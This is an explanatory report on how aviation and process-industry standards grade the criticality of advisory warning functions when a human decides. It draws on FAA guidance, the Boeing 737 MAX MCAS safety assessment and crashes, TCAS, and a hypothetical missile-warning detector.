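# Assigning criticality levels to advisory warning functions with humans in the loop

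## What is a criticality level, and why is it hard to give one to a warning that only advises?

A criticality level is a grade that engineers give a system function to set how carefully they must develop and check it. The grade depends on the harm a failure could cause. Software that moves an airliner's control surfaces belongs near the top of the scale, and software that runs the seat-back films belongs at the bottom. Aviation, nuclear power, railways, the process industries (oil, gas and chemicals) and armed forces all grade functions in a similar way, each with its own letters or numbers.

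Criticality is harder to grade for an advisory function, which informs or recommends while a person decides and acts, than for a machine that acts by itself. (Aviation also uses "advisory" for its least urgent class of cockpit alert, but the wider sense applies here.) A cockpit alarm causes harm only indirectly, through a pilot who believes a wrong alarm or has no reason to look when the alarm is absent. An engineer who grades the alarm therefore has to assume something about the pilot. If the engineer lowers the required level, or the claimed risk, because a person will probably catch the failure, that reduction is called a human mitigation credit.

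### From a function to a level

*System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on certifying large aeroplanes. Under this guidance, the manufacturer lists the functions of the aircraft and its systems. For each function, engineers identify the failure conditions, which are the ways it can go wrong, judged by their effect on the aircraft and on people. They sort these conditions into five classes of severity. Each class above the mildest has a tolerable probability, which is lower for more severe classes. Severity also determines the development assurance level (DAL), from A, the most rigorous, to E.

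The table matches the FAA's classes to the letters, following *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing software for certification. The last column gives the number of objectives a software developer must meet under DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance for airborne software. Those numbers come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

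| Severity class | Typical effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Level | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1e-9 or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few serious or fatal injuries | 1e-7 or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 1e-5 or less | C | 62 |
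| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra workload | 1e-3 or less (reference only) | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E | – |

Where several failure conditions are possible, the gravest one governs. Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, ties the level to the "worst credible failure condition".

The figure of 1e-9, one in a billion, comes from rough estimates. British regulators who certified Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left 1e-7 per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 1e-9 per hour. The FAA still uses the result, but as an aid to judgment. A system that meets the number can still be unacceptable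 if experience shows that the failure can happen, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is.

### Levels for functions that rarely act

The process industries instead ask how much a protective function must reduce an existing risk. They express the answer as a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, which comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. A typical example is a shutdown system that closes a valve when pressure gets too high. It may not be needed for years, so the relevant measure is the chance that it fails when it is needed.

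*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text on the standard, gives the example of a function that fails on at most one demand in 200, a probability of failure on demand of 0.005. If dangerous pressure arises once a year, the function fails to prevent an accident about once in 200 years. The risk reduction factor is the reciprocal of the failure probability, in this case 200, which falls within SIL 2. The ranges below, from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), apply to functions that face less than one demand a year on average.

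| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1e-5 to 1e-4 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1e-4 to 1e-3 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1e-3 to 1e-2 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 1e-2 to 1e-1 | 10 to 100 |

A function that reduces risk by a factor of ten or less gets no SIL. Inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive call such functions "sub-SIL", according to its *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*. Some industries exclude SIL 4, the highest level, because they think it unrealistic to build and operate a function to that standard, though railway signalling depends on it.

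### Random faults and design errors

A level is not a measured reliability, even though both tables contain probabilities, because equipment fails for two different reasons.

A random hardware fault occurs when a part wears out or breaks. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but large numbers of similar parts fail at a fairly steady rate, so engineers can use that rate in calculations and can install spares. The 61508 Association calculates a risk reduction factor of 777 for a shutdown system with duplicated electronics, two valves and three pressure sensors, two of which must agree. A larger allowance for faults that strike duplicate parts together lowers the factor to 717, and a further allowance for routine tests that miss some faults lowers it to 295. The result stays within SIL 2 throughout, but the two changes of assumption cut it by more than half, even though engineers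 know how to quantify this part of the problem.

A design error is a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code. It is present in every copy of the system from the first day and takes effect when particular circumstances trigger it. A second identical computer is no protection, since it will fail in the same way at the same moment. A new design has no failure record, and the figures of 777 and 295 do not account for design errors. The faults of a detector trained on data are mostly design errors. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, note that data, more than instructions, determine how such a component behaves, and every copy of it has the same flaws.

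Levels exist mainly to deal with design errors. The FAA explains that engineers cannot test every state of a complex system, so they rely on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. Severity determines how much of that work they must do. Lundteigen similarly describes the SIL as a way to grade effort. IEC 61508 highly recommends automated checking of error-prone parts of a programming language at SIL 3 and 4, and leaves it optional at lower levels. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) likewise defines aviation's level as one that the safety assessment assigns and that sets the rigour developers must show.

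Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, says it is a conundrum how more rigour leads to a lower rate of failure. Between Level B and Level A, the tolerable probability of failure falls a hundredfold, while the number of objectives rises only from 69 to 71. Building on earlier work by reliability researchers, Rushby asks how likely it is that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software contributes no failures, so the chance of failure on a given demand is the chance that the software is imperfect multiplied by the chance that imperfect software fails on that demand. With illustrative values of one in 1,000 and one in 100, the product is one in 100,000. More evidence of correctness raises confidence that the software is perfect, and so lowers the product. The logic is sound, but the chance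 that the software is imperfect is still a matter of opinion.

Field experience does not settle the matter. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, a paper on the predecessor of DO-178C, Daniels (2014) observed that over 22,000 certified jets were flying and nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software failure. But Daniels knew of no public evidence of the defect rate that Level A achieves, or of any difference between the levels. One code analysis cited in the paper found no significant difference in anomalies between Level A and Level B. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software acted on false sensor readings, happened after the paper was published. They fit its finding that in most incidents the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. A Level A label on a warning system is therefore good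 evidence that it was developed with care, but poor evidence that it will be wrong only once in a billion hours.

### Four ways a warning can fail

An officer on shift at a missile-warning centre receives a report of a launch from a detector, which consists of sensors and the software that reads their signals. The report gives the launch's place, time and heading, and the number of missiles. The officer's crew then has minutes to judge whether an attack is real, where it comes from and how large it is, a task known as attack assessment. A national leader decides how to respond.

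To grade the detector, an engineer needs to know its failure conditions, which are easier to list than the software's complexity might suggest. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can endanger an aircraft near the ground. Its software may be complex, but its potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. For the launch detector, it helps to split the last of these into two, which gives four failure conditions.

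A false warning reports a launch that did not happen. A missed warning occurs when missiles are in the air and the detector is running but reports nothing. A wrong description reports a real launch with incorrect details, such as fifty missiles instead of one or the wrong country of origin. Silent loss occurs when the detector has stopped working but the screen looks the same as on a quiet day.

Rushby remarks that malfunction is often more serious than loss of function, which is true of a warning system as long as the crew knows about the loss. An officer who knows the screen is dead can turn to other sources, but one who doesn't know takes the blank display as reassurance, possibly for weeks. In aviation, such a fault is called latent, and there are limits on how long it may last. If a latent fault could combine with another failure to produce a hazardous or catastrophic result, one approach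 the FAA accepts is to multiply the fault's hourly rate by the hours it can stay hidden and keep the result at or below one in a thousand. A fault that arises once in 10,000 hours would then need a check every ten hours.

False and missed warnings are measured in different units. A missed warning matters only when somebody attacks, so the natural measure is failures per demand, as for the shutdown valve. A false warning can arise in any hour of peacetime, so its measure is failures per hour. IEC 61508 has a separate scale for functions that work continuously. On that scale, SIL 1 permits dangerous failures at a rate approaching one in 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years, and SIL 4 requires fewer than one in 11,000 years. Making a given detector more sensitive reduces missed launches but increases false warnings, and careful development cannot remove this trade-off.

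### Two opposed readings

The hard step is severity. What does a false warning on the officer's screen actually cause?

One view is that a false warning does little harm, because a person decides how to respond. The officer can check other sensors, call another site, and consider whether an attack makes sense that day, so a false report only adds a few minutes of work. In aviation's terms that is a minor failure condition, and the software needs only Level D. Aviation practice supports this view, since it lets analysts take into account, within limits, a crew's ability to recognise a failure and respond to it. The view is also attractive for a practical reason, which is that Level A is demanding, and a useful detector that cannot meet it might otherwise never reach the crew.

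The opposite answer is that advice should be given the same severity as the decision it informs, because the officer has little other evidence and almost no time. If the report is most of the evidence, the officer's judgment will largely follow the detector's output. A false warning could then contribute to a nuclear launch, and a missed attack could hit a country before its leaders knew of it. Both outcomes are catastrophic, which means Level A. The FAA counts two deaths as "multiple fatalities", so aviation's top class covers both a small accident and a war.

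The two answers are three levels apart, and the difference depends entirely on what the engineer believes about the officer. The rate of harm equals the rate of wrong reports multiplied by the share the officer lets through. If the detector errs at the rate aviation tolerates for minor failures, 1e-3 per hour, and the outcome must meet the catastrophic limit of 1e-9 per hour, the officer can let through only one wrong report in a million. An officer who caught nine in ten would let through 100,000 times too many. This calculation is only an illustration, because a level is not a measured rate.

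Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, even against other evidence, is a reason to doubt that people check so well. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe its two usual forms. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong automated advice, which is the danger with a false warning or a wrong description. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, which is the danger with a missed warning or silent loss. Their examples include the British Post Office, where reliance on a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters despite substantial evidence of error. The case shows that the bias can persist despite contrary evidence, even with years to investigate. It doesn't show how often an officer with a few minutes would give in to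 it.

Kahn and colleagues also discuss harm from the reverse bias, against the automation, which further complicates the first reading. An officer who can reject a false warning can also reject a true one, so the human check that reduces one risk may increase the other. The check also does little about missed warnings, because no report arrives to prompt a second look.

Much therefore depends on independent information, meaning evidence that reaches the crew without passing through the detector and that does not fail for the same reasons. A radar may qualify if it detects the same missiles by a different physical method. A second display that uses the detector's own satellite feed is not independent, even if many officers consult it.

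## How much credit does an aircraft safety assessment give to the crew?

An aircraft safety assessment can count on the crew completely or not at all. The FAA sets the conditions in Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, the August 2024 guidance that also defines the severity classes and their tolerable probabilities. The circular describes one way to comply with the underlying regulation that the FAA will accept, but a manufacturer may propose another.

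The crew matters to the analysis when a design is safe only if someone notices a failure and responds. For example, if the cabin slowly loses pressure and the pilots put on oxygen masks and descend, the passengers have an unpleasant flight. If the pilots don't notice, everyone on board may lose consciousness.

### Three checks, then full credit

Before counting on the pilots, the manufacturer has to verify three things. The aircraft must provide the indication, so its sensors and logic must detect the situation every time, whatever the cause, phase of flight or operating conditions. The pilots must recognise the indication, and it must be reasonable to expect them to carry out the right action successfully and in time.

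Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists, who study how people use equipment, judge whether the design passes. They consider service experience and what would happen if the crew performed the action badly or not at all. They may need a simulator session or a test flight to assess complex situations. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength or interfere with other safety tasks, and the flight manual must describe it.

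The FAA does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible at present, so it does not ask for an error rate. If the pilots can recognise the indication and the response doesn't overload them, the analyst may treat the action as "satisfactorily accomplished". Otherwise, the manufacturer must change the task or the system. Even if pilots would catch nine failures in ten, the analyst can't claim a tenfold risk reduction, as is possible for an operator's response in a chemical plant.

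The advantage of this approach is that an engineer cannot invent a small probability of pilot error, multiply it by a small probability of equipment failure and claim a result of one in a billion. If the human check looks doubtful, something has to change. The drawback is that a pass gives the crew more credit than any realistic probability would, because it effectively assumes that the crew never fails.

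### What the credit does to severity

The credit has its largest effect when engineers assign the severity class. The FAA tells them to consider whatever would alleviate or intensify a failure's effects. Alleviating factors include another working system that does the same job and the crew's ability to recognise the failure and reduce its effects. Intensifying factors include bad weather and a long diversion to the nearest airport. Smoke or a lost radio link can also make it harder for the crew to cope. Analysts should consider the complexity of the action, the crew's training and the number of failures the crew faces. They need to combine only those factors they expect to occur together.

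The FAA cautions that crew action should not stand in for appropriate system design, and that the analyst should consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. A severe result from inaction may count as an "unsafe system operating condition" rather than automatically restoring the higher class. That condition brings requirements for alerting the crew and evaluating their response, so the usual remedy for dependence on the crew is a better warning.

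Suppose that the loss of cabin pressure is catastrophic if the crew does nothing and major if they respond. If the assessment gives the crew full credit for responding, it classifies the failure as major, and the development assurance level falls from A to C. The tolerable probability rises from 1e-9 to 1e-5 per flight hour, a factor of 10,000. If real crews missed one failure in a hundred, the catastrophe could occur at a rate of 1e-7 per hour, a hundred times the limit for catastrophic failures. To stay within that limit, they could miss no more than one in 10,000. The manufacturer never has to show that crews are this reliable, because the FAA thinks nobody can measure crew reliability.

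The lower class also removes protections. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so a major condition may depend on one sensor if that sensor rarely fails. Catastrophic and hazardous conditions normally need a detailed safety analysis, but a good service record on similar aircraft is often enough for a major one. If assessors are optimistic about pilots, the design may therefore lack both a second sensor and the analysis that might have shown it was needed.

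### When the warning itself fails

Crew credit depends on the warning, so the FAA also has rules for failures of annunciations, its term for any alert or indication. When a system failure would be catastrophic if unnoticed, the combination of that failure and the failure of its annunciation must stay within the limit for catastrophic failures.

The FAA also treats the loss of the annunciation as a failure condition, even when the system it monitors is working, because the loss leaves the crew less able to cope. The condition is classed as major by default, and a manufacturer who wants a lower class has to justify it. A similar rule covers some equipment that protects against outside events. Where a cargo hold has a single fire protection system, any single failure that disables the protection should meet the criteria for a major condition.

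These defaults put a warning function at Level C before anyone has discussed how good the crew is. They weaken the previous section's argument that advice is a minor matter because a person decides. The FAA starts by presuming the opposite, at least when a warning fails to appear.

The text covers unwanted alerts in much less detail. The manufacturer "should assess" them, and the monitoring should detect as many genuine failures and report as few false ones as current technology allows. The FAA gives no default class for a false alert. It accepts that alerts can do harm, since it allows designers to suppress them during take-off and other phases when knowing about a problem or trying to correct it would be more dangerous than not knowing about it.

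### How Boeing graded MCAS

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed what happens when the judgment about the crew is wrong. The MAX is a version of the 737 with larger engines. In some conditions, these engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

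MCAS used a single angle-of-attack sensor and was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The pilots could stop or reverse it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which move the same stabiliser. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

MCAS acted without the crew's approval, so it was not an advisory function. But Boeing's safety case relied, like that of an advisory function, on a person to notice and correct the machine's errors. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined this reliance while assisting both foreign inquiries. According to its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could.

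Boeing gave three reasons. Pilots would readily notice the stabiliser moving, because a trim wheel beside them turns, the control column gets heavier and the flight path changes. They could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim switches. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a failure they already trained for, and follow the standard procedure. That procedure includes disconnecting the electric trim with two cutout switches and then turning the trim wheel by hand. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models. One of them, that a pilot will act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, came from the FAA's guidance on flight testing.

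The FAA also convened an outside panel, with members from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the FAA itself. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), adds a second classification. Boeing rated an MCAS failure condition in a less usual part of the aircraft's flight range as hazardous, which has a limit of 1e-7 per hour. To meet the limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the system failure by 1e-3, the probability that the aircraft would be in that part of the range. This allowed the system to fail at a rate of 1e-4 per hour, ten times the limit for a major condition, which is less severe than a hazardous one. The panel thought the 1e-3 figure was a tool for choosing flight tests and did not belong in a safety calculation.

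### Four seconds

The time allowed for the pilots to respond had a weak basis. Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before correcting a staged malfunction, often one second for recognition and three for reaction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat these four seconds as a prediction of how any pilot would respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move a little over one degree, which a pilot should easily overcome.

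The panel found no studies that supported the three-second reaction time. The figure goes back decades, and the panel cites guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots found substantially longer reaction times, even for events the pilots expected. FAA studies of general aviation pilots, who fly mostly small private aircraft, found delays of many seconds and sometimes many minutes. The panel does not say that any of these studies tested a failure like that of MCAS, so they cannot be used to set the right number, but they are better evidence than a convention whose basis the panel could not identify. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, while airline pilots on a routine flight do not.

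Boeing tested its assumptions in an engineering simulator, but the test omitted alerts that a real fault could cause. According to the NTSB, engineers moved the simulated stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate a cause, such as a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. A faulty sensor would also have triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

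In March 2016, after the first analysis, Boeing decided to extend MCAS, which it had developed for high speeds, to low speeds as well. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left its class unchanged. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any software version after the one that covered high speeds only. Boeing had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, since the crew would restore the balance after each. It had also already rated the failure of one angle-of-attack sensor combined with wrong readings from the other as catastrophic, so it did not separately examine wrong readings from a single sensor. A draft of the crew manual described MCAS, but the description was removed in early 2016.

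### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and his instruments showed a lower airspeed and altitude than the first officer's. The first officer asked a controller to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back, and about five seconds later it moved nose-down again.

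The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. The NTSB reports that after they retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement with the trim switches, though only partly for the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about twelve minutes after take-off, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). All 189 people on board died.

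A different crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight, with the same sensor fault and the stick shaker active throughout. After the stabiliser had moved several times, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off its electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists, including the one for a runaway stabiliser, and flew to their destination using the manual trim wheel.

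Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the MAX flight manual. The addition described the possible effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and required pilots to set the stabiliser trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The stick shaker and a general caution alert came on together. After the flaps retracted, the stabiliser moved nose-down for nine seconds.

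The captain partly countered the first movement and fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and then apparently used them. This stopped MCAS, but they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were no longer at cutout. Five seconds later the stabiliser moved nose-down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

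As Boeing expected, the crews noticed the movement and repeatedly trimmed against it. But no crew went straight to the runaway stabiliser procedure, which was harder to carry out than the assessment allowed for. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel grows with speed and with the imbalance. Pilots who cut off the electric trim before correcting the imbalance may therefore find the wheel hard to turn. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce this force.

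### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response. The pilots' responses differed across the three flights, and none matched the assumptions behind the "major" classification. The NTSB accepts that training, experience and operating practice also affect how people react, but holds that designers should limit the consequences of human error.

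It made seven recommendations to the FAA. Boeing and the makers of other large US-certified aircraft should recheck every assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to uncommanded control movements, and take into account all the alerts that could accompany the failure. The FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem. It should develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its regulations. It should also set standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first when many alerts arrive together, and then require those systems.

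The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had used pilot action as a primary protection before trying to eliminate the hazard, contrary to its own instructions for safe design. MCAS did not compare sensor readings, and nothing limited its authority to a level consistent with the hazard class Boeing had assigned it. The panel recommended that the FAA examine all major hazards for which crew action is a key protection, to see whether they are potentially catastrophic. It also recommended basing assumed response times on research and testing what happens when pilots do not respond as assumed.

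Both bodies worked from preliminary accident reports, and the panel's recommendations did not need the agreement of all its members. One of the three crews handled the fault, but three flights are too few to show how often pilots would fail. The exact rate hardly matters, however, for a rule that gives the crew full credit. If Boeing had assumed that even one crew in ten would fail, an activation would have carried a substantial chance of catastrophe, and a design that depended on one sensor would have been very hard to defend.

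The first two safety issues in a later FAA review (2021) concerned the equipment. They were the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor and the way MCAS reset itself and repeated its commands. Better-prepared pilots might have saved both aircraft, as the earlier Lion Air crew saved theirs, but they would not have had to if MCAS had used a second sensor.

### Section 115 and the 2024 circular

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. According to the FAA, the 2024 circular carries out an instruction from section 115 of the Act that manufacturers clearly document certain technical details and failure modes, along with the time pilots take to respond to them. For MCAS, the most useful effect of this documentation would have been to show the four-second assumption to a reviewer who could ask where it came from.

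The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022) set out the proposed rule changes that December. The final rule followed in August 2024. The circular came out a few days later and replaced the 1988 version, which was in force when the FAA certified the MAX.

Industry working groups had proposed much of this reform in 2001 and 2010, before the accidents, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that delay had left manufacturers free to use "geriatric guidance". As early as 1982, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* required analysts to account for the crew's role by considering the warning cues, the corrective action and the ability to detect faults, and the 2024 text is a more careful version of the same principle.

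The current guidance would probably have made the MCAS assessment harder to pass. The analyst must now consider how much time pilots need, how many failures they face and what happens if they do nothing. A simulator test that left out the stick shaker would be hard to defend under these requirements. But the manufacturer still decides which alerts accompany a failure, and specialists still judge whether a crew will cope. The section on flight-crew action sets no response time in seconds and no standard method for measuring one.

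In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that nobody had a way to estimate the probability of human error for a particular design. By 2019 the NTSB believed that more rigorous methods probably existed, but in 2024 the FAA still held that numerical estimates were not feasible. The NTSB and FAA positions are compatible, since a good simulator study can expose a bad assumption without producing a reliable error rate. But the 2024 circular lets the manufacturer judge whether a situation is complex enough to need such a study.

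### Will the crew disbelieve a false warning?

The circular does include a test of whether pilots will recognise a real problem and respond, and MCAS failed it. The danger of a false warning is different: the crew may believe it when nothing else is wrong.

The three checks do not fit this case well. When analysts verify a crew action, the FAA lets them assume that the indications are working, apart from the failures those indications report. For an advisory function, the indication itself has failed. The check on recognition is also a poor test here, because the FAA wants warnings to be rousing, clear and unambiguous, which helps a crew respond to a true alert but probably makes a false one more convincing. The last check is whether the crew can act in time, but the safe response to a false warning is often to wait and consult other information.

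The FAA recognises that false alerts are a hazard, since it has manufacturers assess unwanted ones. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) has evaluators confirm that an alerting system does not produce nuisance alerts. These measures address how often false alerts occur and how much they distract, but not how a manufacturer would show that a crew will reject a false alert. Collision and terrain warnings received their criticality levels under this same general approach.

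On a more generous reading, a manufacturer could still claim the credit, because a false alert is a failure condition and the crew's ability to recognise a failure condition is an alleviating factor. The three checks would then be that something indicates the alert is false, that the crew recognise this, and that they hold back from acting on it in time. The MAX flights are a partial example, because the stick shaker was giving a false stall warning. The crew who survived had a second set of instruments that disagreed with the first, and one of their checklists was for unreliable airspeed.

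An assessor can judge the officer at the missile-warning centre on the same terms, but only by analogy, because the FAA wrote the circular for aircraft accidents and its definition of external events excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. If the detector reports a launch and a radar covering the same area shows nothing, the officer has an indication that the report may be false. The assessor can then test whether officers notice the conflict and act on it within the available minutes. If the officer has only the detector's own screen, there is no such indication, so the first check fails and the credit is zero. The false warning then takes the severity of whatever follows when people believe it.

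A missed warning fails the same check unless another sensor detects the launch. If none does, the failure would be at least major under the defaults for lost annunciations, and the harm from an unnoticed attack would raise its classification.

Even a successful test with false warnings would not show that officers can tell false reports from true ones, because they could pass it by doubting every report that lacked immediate confirmation, including a report of a real launch that the radar had not yet picked up. The FAA's checks treat recognition as a single ability that a crew either has or lacks. To grade the detector, an assessor would need to know how often the same officers, under the same time pressure, reject false reports and how often they reject true ones.

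## What levels do existing cockpit warnings carry, and why?

Regulators have already set the levels for two cockpit warnings, so manufacturers do not have to argue about the crew's role from scratch. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) warns of other aircraft, and a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) warns that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Both leave the pilot in control. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) defines collision avoidance equipment as a source of "advice to the pilot". Leaving the decision to a person did not give either system a low level. The main TCAS II software is Level B, and terrain warning software on airliners is Level C.

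### Warnings, cautions and advisories

Aviation sorts cockpit alerts into three classes by urgency. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria for the Installation Approval of a Terrain Awareness and Warning* (2000) defines the two most urgent classes for terrain alerts. A warning requires immediate action from the crew, while a caution requires their immediate awareness and normally some action afterwards. An advisory, in this narrow cockpit sense, is something the crew should know about and may have to act on later.

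Both TCAS II alerts are called advisories, but in these classes the traffic advisory is a caution and the resolution advisory (RA) is a warning. TCAS II issues a traffic advisory when another aircraft is about 20 to 48 seconds from its closest point, so that the pilots can look for it. If the danger persists, an RA follows at 15 to 35 seconds, with a spoken instruction such as "climb, climb" and a display of the vertical speed to fly. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017) specifies an amber caution light for the traffic advisory and a red warning light for the RA.

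An alert's colour doesn't determine its criticality level either. A terrain warning is as urgent as a resolution advisory (RA), but the terrain warning's software has a lower level.

### Level B for collision avoidance

The FAA distinguishes three ways an RA can go wrong. An RA is incorrect if another aircraft is a threat and a fault makes TCAS command a manoeuvre that reduces separation. It is missing if it comes late or not at all while a threat is present. It is false if it results from a malfunction or a false track, such as a track of an aircraft that isn't there. These correspond roughly to the launch detector's wrong description, missed warning and false warning.

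An incorrect or missing RA caused by software is a hazardous failure condition, so the FAA requires Level B for software that generates RAs. For the installed system, it also limits the probability of TCAS being unavailable to 1e-3 per flight hour. False RAs, incorrect RAs caused by hardware, and missing RAs with no sign that the function has failed each have a limit of 1e-4 per hour in terminal airspace (the busy area around airports) and 1e-5 en route.

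These limits are much looser than the usual 1e-7 for a hazardous condition. The FAA accepts 1e-5 because air traffic controllers also keep aircraft apart and pilots must watch for and avoid each other, which it considers a partial mitigation. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation on FAA policy, adds that these safeguards do not permit lowering the severity to minor, and that the software must still meet Level B.

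This hundredfold credit for human mitigation applies to the probability but not to the criticality level. The general rules on crew action give no such fixed credit. The credit is based on people who might keep the aircraft apart without TCAS, not on pilots recognizing a bad RA.

The FAA gives no data for the factor of 100, and the safeguards are less independent than they look. Controllers' secondary radar and TCAS both rely on transponders, the radios that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) notes that a wrong altitude fed to a transponder spreads to both air traffic control and the TCAS of other aircraft. Pilots cannot see traffic in cloud, and TCAS matters most when the controller's separation has already failed. The FAA also explains only the 1e-5 limit, not why the limit near airports is ten times looser.

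Level B addresses design errors, which these probabilities largely leave out. Every manufacturer must implement the same collision avoidance logic, because two aircraft in an encounter have to choose compatible manoeuvres. A mistake in that logic would therefore be present in both aircraft. The FAA and its contractors did the assurance work on the shared logic, and manufacturers are responsible for the remaining software.

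### When would a hidden fault meet a real threat?

A fault that causes incorrect or missing resolution advisories (RAs) does no harm until another aircraft comes too close. The FAA lets analysts assume one potential threat every 10 hours in terminal airspace and one every 200 hours en route. How often a fault and a threat coincide depends on what the probability limits measure.

The hourly limits may apply to the bad RAs themselves, in which case they already account for how often threats occur. With one threat every ten hours, a limit of 1e-4 per hour allows TCAS to fail on one threat in 1,000. En route, with one threat every 200 hours, a limit of 1e-5 per hour allows it to fail on one in 500. These failure rates per threat are close, which would explain why the hourly limit is stricter where there is less traffic.

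The limits may instead measure how often the fault arises. A fault that arises at 1e-4 per hour near airports and lasts one hour would coincide with a threat about once in 100,000 hours. En route, the same calculation gives once in 20 million hours. But a hidden fault can last much longer than an hour. If it lasts 100 hours of flying near airports, the aircraft will meet about ten threats in that time. Almost every fault will then coincide with at least one, and the rate rises to about once in 10,000 hours.

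The FAA does not say which calculation it intends, or how long it expects a hidden fault to last. Its reference to incorrect and missing RA "event(s)" favours the first calculation, but false RAs have the same pair of limits even though they can occur without a threat. For en-route flight, the two calculations differ by a factor of 200 if the fault lasts an hour. The problem would be worse for a launch detector, because nuclear attacks are too rare to measure an encounter rate.

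### Silent loss graded as minor

In 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided head-on over Brazil. Everyone on the 737 died, and the Embraer landed safely. According to Maggard, many things contributed, but the Embraer's transponder and TCAS were inactive without its pilots noticing, so TCAS gave no alert in either cockpit.

The accident led the FAA to strengthen its requirements for alerting the crew when TCAS stops working. For new installations, the 2017 circular requires an amber alert in the pilots' main field of view when TCAS or the transponder fails or is on standby. The FAA also corrected some manufacturers and its own engineers, who had treated a missing RA as a simple loss of function and therefore graded it minor. It explained that the loss is minor only if the crew are told, because an unannounced loss can cause a missing RA, which is hazardous.

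The mistake lowers the software from Level B to Level D. Maggard reported in 2023 that it persisted, and that some applicants and FAA offices had even assessed silent loss as having no safety effect. The mistake is easy to make with any advisory function. A crew can manage without a warning only if they know it has been lost, and an engineer may overlook this when reasoning that crews managed before the warning existed.

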